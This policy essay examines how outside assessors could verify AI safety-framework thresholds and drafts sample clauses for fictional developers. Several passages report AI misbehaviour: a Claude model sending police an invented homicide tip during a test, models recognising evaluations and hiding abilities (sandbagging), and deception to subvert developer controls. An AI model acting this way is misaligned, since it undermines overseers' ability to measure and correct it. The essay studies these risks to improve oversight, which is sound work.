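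Most categories in California's definition of a "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Two lawyers could agree on everything in the logs and still disagree about whether the deception demonstrated such an increase.

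A trigger that depends on a reported incident is easy to verify, but someone has to notice the incident first. During a test, one of Anthropic's Claude models sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) links to an account in which the police call the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had the tip all along but apparently did not know that a model had written it, so such a trigger would not have been met until the developer reported the incident.

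### Test scores and models that recognise tests

A test score is useful as a trigger because a second assessor can rerun the test. But the score also depends on the software tools around the model, the time allowed for each task, and whether the model's safeguards are switched off. If a framework names a test without fixing these conditions, honest assessors could report different scores.

Even under fixed conditions, the score may be very imprecise. METR estimates the length of software task that a model fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In February 2026, it estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR called the measurement extremely noisy because the model could already do nearly all of METR's test tasks. If a framework had set a threshold at 40 hours, METR could not have told whether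 the model had crossed it.

Developers mostly use quick tests to rule a threshold out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. Ruling a threshold out this way works only if a low score reflects a lack of ability, and a model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose.

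Models can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. This matters most for thresholds about how a model behaves, while the worry for thresholds about what it can do is that it may hide its abilities.

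Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether outsiders could tell when models were hiding their abilities. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Questioning the models failed when they imitated a weaker model convincingly. Examining their internal workings was more promising but also fallible. Training an underperforming model on a single correct answer consistently restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so it could produce false alarms.

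An assessor who can only send questions to a finished product will struggle to confirm that a model is below a threshold. Permission to retrain the model would help considerably. Confirming that a model is above a threshold is much easier. When OpenAI's Astra took control of a well-defended operating system, the working attack was good evidence of ability, whether or not the model had identified the situation as a test. An outsider could have repeated the attack on the same system.

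### Help to an attacker

The weapons thresholds in safety frameworks concern what people could do with a model's help, so testing the model alone cannot show whether a threshold has been met. The most direct evidence comes from a trial in which some volunteers can use the model and others cannot.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports such a trial. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Some could use the internet and language models, and the rest only the internet. About 5% of the group with models and 7% of the group without them completed the core sequence, so this result is no evidence that the models helped. But the group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that models made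 success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

One competent assessor could conclude from these figures that the models did not "significantly help" novices, and another that they might well have. A larger trial would narrow the range, but it would cost more, take longer, and still not settle how much help counts as significant.

Anthropic has had the same difficulty with its own thresholds, writing in February 2026 that fixed capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

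Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, as a precaution. OpenAI has likewise treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Assessors who cannot agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold may still agree that nobody can rule it out, because that question is much easier.

Nuclear weapons also raise a problem of access. OpenAI says nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, so a private assessor without security clearance could not establish whether a nuclear threshold had been met, however good its methods.

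### Research speed and the lead over rivals

To judge whether AI has doubled the pace of AI research, an assessor has to choose a measure of progress and estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. Applying the measure requires years of internal records. The estimate is a guess, and people directly involved can guess badly.

In 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced software developers. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The result is from early 2025 tools and is little evidence about current models, but it is a good reason to distrust a company's survey of its own staff as evidence of acceleration. The experiment has also become harder to repeat. In February 2026, METR said it was changing the design, partly because more developers were unwilling to work without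 AI.

Anthropic's test for automated research refers to progress over several generations of models, which an assessor could calculate. But two assessors with the same records could choose different measures and reach opposite conclusions. An outsider could more easily check simpler facts, such as the share of experiments run without human approval.

A lead over competitors is hard to establish, even though comparing two models is fairly routine for an assessor who has both. The relevant comparison usually includes models that rivals have not released, and no developer can show an assessor another company's models. Public rankings cover only the models that testers can access. A regulator with access to every leading company could compare unreleased models, as could a private assessor working inside several of them, if its confidentiality agreements allowed it.

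### Outside evaluation in Europe and false statements in California

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models for each systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one the company has already assessed, or the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. In the second case, the company must allow for the added uncertainty. An outsider can check this second exception fairly easily, because a genuine search leaves records.

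The evaluators supply evidence, but the company still makes the decision. The Code does require it to explain its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, which can then use its powers under the Act.

California does not require outside evaluation, but SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe in it how they use outside assessors. A court can therefore decide whether a developer has followed its framework if the state's attorney general brings a case. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

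The duty to comply under the Californian law may not cover a promise that appears only in a company's voluntary policy. OpenAI has designated its governance framework, rather than its better-known Preparedness Framework, to satisfy the law. Anthropic similarly relies on a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, wherever it makes them. The rule exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". An honest but careless claim would therefore fail this test, though it might pass one that required only good faith.

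Suppose a developer announces that its model is below a weapons threshold, and a later trial shows that the model was above it. A court could ask what tests the developer had run and whether a reasonable company would have relied on them. The court would not need to measure the model's capability precisely. The rule works less well for a vague threshold, because the attorney general would struggle to show that the statement was false, and it does not help if the developer never makes a statement.

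### Who would assess, and who must prove the danger?

Under some proposals, outsiders would check a company's conduct but not its scientific conclusions. Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examine reviews of whether a developer has followed its own policy. They discuss who could conduct the reviews, what evidence reviewers could see and how much they could publish. They propose minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, and acknowledge drawbacks, including security risks and damage to a company's reputation.

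An outside reviewer could establish some useful facts with very little room for disagreement, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised before release, and whether and when the right official made a finding. Reviewers could also catch a developer that avoided a duty by never deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold, even if they could not tell whether it had.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole (Amodei, 2026). Amodei had earlier proposed giving embedded evaluators "employee-like access", and Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators. This access would most help outsiders establish research speed and hidden ability, because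 the necessary records never leave the company.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. An embedded evaluator could check the dates in the company's logs without estimating how much the model speeds up research. Legislators would still have to define a new frontier model and decide what counts as improving the next one.

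The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, contains a much harder trigger. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic's June proposal had listed a fourth danger, AI-accelerated AI development (Quartz, 2026), but the reported grounds for blocking a model do not include it.

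The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal judge in Washington, who could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. This is the strictest form of objective review, but the court would be reviewing a prediction. A model that could help novices make a pathogen might be very dangerous even if no one could show that an attack was imminent. A laboratory trial like the eight-week one would also outlast the initial suspension.

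Under the EU's presumption, by contrast, the developer has to show that a model over the compute line is safe enough to escape the extra duties. Those duties are much less drastic than a ban on release, and it is reasonable to ask a government for more evidence before it stops a product. Over the summer, export controls shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models without a hearing, after what Politico, quoted by Bot Mutiny, called "a whirlwind series of phone calls". But a court can protect a company from arbitrary orders without requiring proof that disaster is imminent.

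The draft would give the court some help with evidence. Outside evaluators would assess the models every 180 days and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. They would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence, and developers could pay them if the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would set standards for evaluators.

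A government assessor would avoid that conflict of interest but would need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a framework under which CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The institute suggested that government assessment could still be faster than building a private industry of assessors from nothing, because there are only about five frontier developers.

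Anthropic has said it will rewrite the draft's wording on state laws. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, also said the company was still working out "if or how" Amodei's ideas on pacing could become policy language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement.

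## How would a divided clause for a developer be worded, and where could it fail?

Safeguards are expensive and drive away customers, so a developer will be tempted to drop some when a rival releases a similar model without them. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's clause on rivals already lets it relax safeguards when a rival releases such a model, but OpenAI itself judges whether that has happened. The clauses below show how a developer could give up that judgment and still choose its response. They don't come from a real framework, and their companies, dates and scores are fictional.

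### Three versions of one clause

Northgate, an imaginary developer, protects the cybersecurity features of its model in three ways. It checks the identity of everyone who uses them, a filter blocks requests for help with attacks, and staff review suspicious accounts. Northgate wants a clause for the day a rival releases a similar model with less protection. It could start with a self-judging clause, whose wording borrows from the summary of OpenAI's real clause in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025):

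> If we consider that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may relax our own safeguards as we consider appropriate.

Deleting the first "we consider that" produces a stated-facts clause:

> If another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may relax our own safeguards as we consider appropriate.

An assessor clause also says who finds the facts. It is much longer because it has to define them:

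> 1. We may relax our safeguards against cyber misuse if the Assessor finds that another developer has released a high-risk system to the public without comparable safeguards.
> 2. A system is high-risk if it averages at least 60% over three runs of the Named Test, which the Assessor carries out under the conditions in Schedule 1.
> 3. A system is without comparable safeguards if it lacks at least two of the following: (a) identity checks on every user of its cyber features; (b) a filter that blocks at least 90% of the prompts in Schedule 2; (c) staff review of suspicious accounts within 24 hours.
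> 4. We must prove these facts. We will give the Assessor all the evidence we hold about them, and the Assessor will decide within 21 days. Our safeguards stay in place until then.
> 5. We choose which safeguards to relax and how far, but we will always keep safeguards (b) and (c) at the levels in paragraph 3. We will publish our choice and our reasons. The Assessor may reject the choice only if it breaks this minimum or has no plausible connection with the release.
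> 6. The permission ends after 90 days or, if sooner, 14 days after the Assessor finds that the facts in paragraph 1 no longer exist. We may apply again.

A real clause would name the organisation that acts as Assessor and attach the two schedules.

### One release under each version

On 1 March a rival called Kestrel releases a model to the public. Kestrel asks new users only for an email address, and some of Northgate's customers switch. Northgate runs the 200-task Named Test on Kestrel's model, which completes 124 tasks, or 62%.

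Under the self-judging clause, Northgate concludes that Kestrel's model is high-risk and poorly protected, and drops its own identity checks on 4 March. The clause doesn't define "high-risk", so Northgate could have reached the same conclusion with a score of 50%. Good-faith review probably wouldn't help a critic, because Northgate's belief is at least plausible.

Under the stated-facts clause, Northgate does the same, and a university laboratory objects. The laboratory allowed less time for each task, and Kestrel's model completed only 116 tasks, or 58%. Northgate's belief no longer determines whether the model is high-risk, but nobody has the power to decide the question. The two sides publish their scores, and the identity checks stay off. A court could rule only if a law gave it that power. California's SB 53 might do so if the clause were in the framework that Northgate publishes under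 that law. The judge would then have to decide what "high-risk" means.

Under the assessor clause, the Assessor runs the test three times, and Kestrel's model completes 121, 116 and 117 tasks. The average is 118, or 59%, so Northgate must keep its identity checks. The clause fixes the number of runs in advance because a single run can score above 60%, as the run with 121 tasks did.

These scores are too close together to show much about the model's ability. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of a larger set, a model that can do exactly 60% of that set would usually score between 53% and 67%. The assessor clause avoids an argument about ability by making the score the trigger, but the cutoff is arbitrary.

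In May Kestrel releases a stronger version. It completes 131, 128 and 131 tasks, an average of 65%. The Assessor opens an account with only an email address, so there are no identity checks. Kestrel's filter blocks 310 of the 500 prompts in Schedule 2, or 62%. The Assessor can't find out whether Kestrel's staff review suspicious accounts, but this doesn't matter because two of the listed safeguards are already missing. If the filter had blocked 460 prompts, Northgate would not have proved its case.

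Northgate now chooses its response. Its own filter blocks 98% of the prompts and its staff review accounts within four hours, so it could weaken both, but it decides to drop only the identity checks. The Assessor may think checking phone numbers would have been a wiser compromise, but it can't reject the decision for that reason. It could reject a decision to drop the checks on a feature that Kestrel's model lacks, such as control of factory equipment, because Kestrel's release doesn't help attackers with that.

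| Question | Self-judging clause | Stated-facts clause | Assessor clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Kestrel's model high-risk? | Northgate decides | A question of fact that nobody has power to decide | The Assessor decides, from three test runs |
| Does it lack comparable safeguards? | Northgate decides | A question of fact that nobody has power to decide | The Assessor decides, from a list |
| What may Northgate relax? | Whatever it considers appropriate | Whatever it considers appropriate | Whatever it chooses above the minimum |
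| When must it stop? | When it changes its mind | Unclear | After 90 days at most, unless it applies again |
| Identity checks in March | Dropped | Dropped, amid a dispute | Kept |
| Identity checks in May | Still off | Still off | Dropped, with the filter and staff review kept |

### Why the assessor clause is worded this way

A drafter has to name someone other than the developer to decide whether the trigger has been met. Leaving out the words "we consider", as the assessor clause's trigger does, would not have been enough on its own. OpenAI's clause on rivals also leaves them out, yet OpenAI still confirms the rival's release itself.

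The definitions in paragraphs 2 and 3 limit what both Northgate and the Assessor can decide. The list of safeguards is closed. If it began with "including", Northgate could argue that Kestrel's safeguards fell short because Kestrel offered no rewards for reporting bugs. Two of the three items are also easy to check from outside Kestrel, which matters because Kestrel never agreed to the clause and has no obligation to the Assessor.

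Northgate carries the burden of proof because it is asking to do less than it promised. If the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, the safeguards stay. Northgate must hand over all its evidence because it might have tested Kestrel's model five times and published only the highest score.

The *Riverside Coffee* tribunal had to infer from Nicaragua's own statements when the unrest had ended. The end date spares the Assessor a similar task. It also requires Northgate to prove the facts again every 90 days, and Kestrel may have added identity checks by then.

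The plausibility check on Northgate's response is deliberately weak. In *The rise of self-judging essential security interest clauses in international investment agreements*, Sauvant, Ong and colleagues (2016) examined 1,861 agreements and found self-judging security clauses in 222. Only 17 of those attached a condition such as a ban on arbitrary discrimination. To limit abuse, they suggest narrower definitions, an express duty of good faith, advance notice with reasons, consultation, and a rule that a government may use the exception only as a last resort.

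The assessor clause adopts the narrow definitions and the published reasons. It leaves out the last-resort rule because that rule would require the Assessor to decide whether a milder change would have been enough, a question of necessity that a divided clause leaves to the developer. Sauvant and colleagues concede that even with their limits the clauses "remain self-judging". The assessor clause differs because someone other than Northgate decides whether the trigger has been met.

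### A threshold that creates a duty

Northgate's framework also promises safeguards once one of its own models becomes dangerous. Here Northgate gains if nobody ever makes a finding, so the clause needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes:

> 1. This clause covers every model we train with more than 10²⁶ operations.
> 2. The testing deadline is the day we release the model or 30 days after our staff first use it for ordinary work, whichever comes first.
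> 3. Unless the Assessor finds by the deadline that the model averages below 55% over three runs of the Named Test, the model counts as having crossed the cyber threshold until the Assessor makes that finding.
> 4. While the model counts as having crossed the threshold, we choose its safeguards, but they will include at least a filter and staff review at the levels in our clause on rivals.

Suppose Northgate's staff start using a new model, Heron, on 1 June. If Northgate is slow to give the Assessor access, Heron counts as having crossed the threshold on 1 July, so the delay triggers the duty that Northgate hoped to avoid. The period starts with an event recorded in Northgate's logs, unlike Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analysing riskier internal models, which runs from Anthropic's own determination.

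The clause leaves a gap of up to 30 days in which staff may use a dangerous model without the required safeguards. A stricter version would treat every covered model as having crossed the threshold from the first day. That would be safer, but Northgate would have to apply full safeguards to models that turn out to be harmless.

If the Assessor tests Heron in time and it averages 59%, Northgate must apply the safeguards, because 59% is not below 55%. Kestrel's model also averaged 59% in March, which was too low to count as high-risk. The cutoffs differ deliberately, so that in both cases the safeguards stay on when the score is close to 60%.

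Anthropic had a real result close to a cutoff in 2026. In a public report that August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

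METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. With a cutoff of 2, an estimate of 1.97 creates no duty. If the developer had to show a figure below 1.8 to avoid the duty, the same estimate would trigger it, and nobody would need to settle whether the true figure was slightly above or below 2.

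### Could a free choice of response empty the trigger?

If the assessor clause set no minimum for safeguards, Northgate could wait for the Assessor's finding and then replace all its safeguards with a warning notice. The Assessor would delay this by three weeks at most. The problem is worse for a duty, because a finding that Heron is dangerous achieves nothing if Northgate can respond with trivial safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes much the same criticism of safeguards with no stated level of assurance.

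A minimum removes most of this danger, but its numbers need to be chosen carefully. If the share of the 500 prompts that the filter blocks fell from 98% to 90%, it would let through 50 prompts instead of 10. Northgate also writes the minimum itself. It has to do so before it knows which rival it will want to match, and critics can compare the figures with its current practice, but neither guarantees a good minimum.

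More people inside the company can also share the decision. If a comparison with rivals is a major reason for Anthropic's decision to go ahead despite high risks, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The report must also describe what Anthropic knows about its competitors' models and safeguards. The chief executive therefore can't accept the argument alone, though neither body is an outside reviewer.

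### Are "comparable safeguards" a fact at all?

Whether two sets of safeguards are comparable seems to be a matter of opinion. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's own Safety Advisory Group makes the comparison, considering "any public evidence" of what rivals have done. Research offers limited help, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically measure a new model against the tools people can already get.

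The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* uses a similar phrase, "similarly safe", when it exempts some models from outside evaluation. The test depends partly on comparable benchmark performance, which makes it more definite, but two models can perform equally well and have very different safeguards.

The assessor clause replaces the comparison with a count, so no one has to weigh Northgate's safeguards against a rival's. A rival qualifies only if it has at most one of the listed safeguards, while Northgate must always keep two, so Northgate has more of them than any rival that qualifies.

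Counting safeguards is a crude test that can give the wrong result. Suppose Kestrel had no identity checks and a poor filter but had built its model so that it could not write working attack code outside a sealed environment. Kestrel might be safer than Northgate, yet the clause would still release Northgate from its promise. A drafter could let the Assessor refuse permission if an unlisted safeguard works at least as well as a listed one. This would bring some judgment back into the trigger, but the Assessor would exercise that judgment and could use it only to keep safeguards in place.

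### What happens when the test goes out of date?

Any fixed threshold will eventually become outdated. People who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that its duties would fall on about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warned that the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations might soon stop serving its purpose, though it may have been appropriate when it applied to only a handful of models. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Northgate's clause could become outdated in the same way.

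The clause could let the Assessor replace the test each year. The Assessor would run the old and new tests on the same older models and set the new cutoff so that it divides those models the same way the old one did. Each release should be judged by the test and cutoff in force on the day of release, so that no one can choose a test to suit a particular case.

Northgate could also game the test, and its incentive depends on the clause. It wants Kestrel's model to score high, so it may give that model more time and better tools than the rules allow. Having the Assessor run the test under fixed conditions largely prevents this. Northgate wants Heron to score low, so it could avoid training Heron on similar tasks. Heron might also recognise the test and underperform. The Assessor should therefore keep some tasks secret and be allowed to retrain Heron.

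OpenAI handles the limits of testing by setting "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance and then letting its advisory group consider all the other evidence. The assessor could have narrower discretion. It could decide that a low-scoring model had crossed the threshold if it explained why in writing, but it could not clear a model that scored high.

### Would review be too slow in an emergency?

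A delay of 21 days usually loses Northgate some sales and does not endanger anyone. It could be dangerous if defenders needed the model quickly, for example if attackers were using Kestrel's model against hospitals while hospital engineers waited for Northgate to check their identities. Neither clause makes Northgate wait for anyone when it wants to add safeguards in an emergency.

Reviewers can confirm some facts much faster than others. Under the EU's Code, developers should report incidents affecting critical infrastructure within two days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Anthropic gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report. Confirming a public release and running one test three times should take less time than reviewing a whole report.

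The clause could also allow provisional action. Northgate could relax a safeguard for seven days once it published the facts it relied on, but would have to restore the safeguard if the Assessor had not confirmed those facts by then. It could do this only once for each release, since a developer could otherwise keep renewing the seven days. But restoring identity checks after a week would not undo what an attacker did in the meantime, so the minimum should apply from the first hour.

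### Assessors who depend on the developer

If Northgate chooses and pays the Assessor, the Assessor may be reluctant to decide against it. At Anthropic, the Trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

Some evidence suggests that assessors with access will disagree in public. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR objected that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. But METR's disagreement had no automatic consequence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence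 on developers' decisions. The assessor clause addresses this by specifying the consequence of each finding.

That power makes the Assessor's independence more important, because Northgate has more to gain from a friendly Assessor. The clause should appoint the Assessor for a fixed term, require Northgate to pay the fees in advance, and forbid dismissal while a decision is pending. If the Assessor resigns, the burden of proof protects the public for a while, because Northgate cannot relax anything until it has a new Assessor.

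A developer may also want time before an unfavourable finding is published. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use. A finding that Heron has crossed a threshold should still take effect on the day the Assessor makes it, even if the details remain confidential for a month.

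### Secrecy and access

The Assessor needs evidence, and developers have good reasons to keep some of it from competitors. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers knew that evidence was missing but could not check METR's reasoning.

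What the Assessor sees matters more for a divided clause than what the public sees. Judges sometimes decide cases on confidential evidence, and an Assessor can do the same. If Northgate withholds evidence from the Assessor, the gap counts against Northgate under both clauses, because it can't use that evidence to prove that a rival lacks safeguards or that its own model is below the threshold.

This works only if the Assessor knows that something is missing. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the limits on OpenAI's embedded assessors. None of them can read the company's internal messages, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet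 exist for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Those limits would matter less for Kestrel's public model, which the Assessor can test directly. They would be a serious weakness for Heron, because an employee who knew that Heron had scored 70% in an unreported test could not simply tell the Assessor. A clause should let any employee speak to the Assessor in confidence. It should also let the Assessor tell the public what it could not examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo secured this right for its four-month pilot at OpenAI.

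### Rewriting the clause

Northgate is the only party to its framework, so it could escape all of this by amending the framework. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026. Its board must approve changes in consultation with the Trust, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Many of those revisions were improvements, so banning amendments would be a mistake.

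A notice period would be better. Northgate could promise that any amendment loosening a safeguard, a cutoff or the Assessor's powers takes effect only after 90 days and never applies to a release that has already happened. It would also have to promise not to shorten the notice period without giving 90 days' notice. Northgate could still weaken the clause in April for a release it expected in August, but its customers, critics and regulators would have three months to object.
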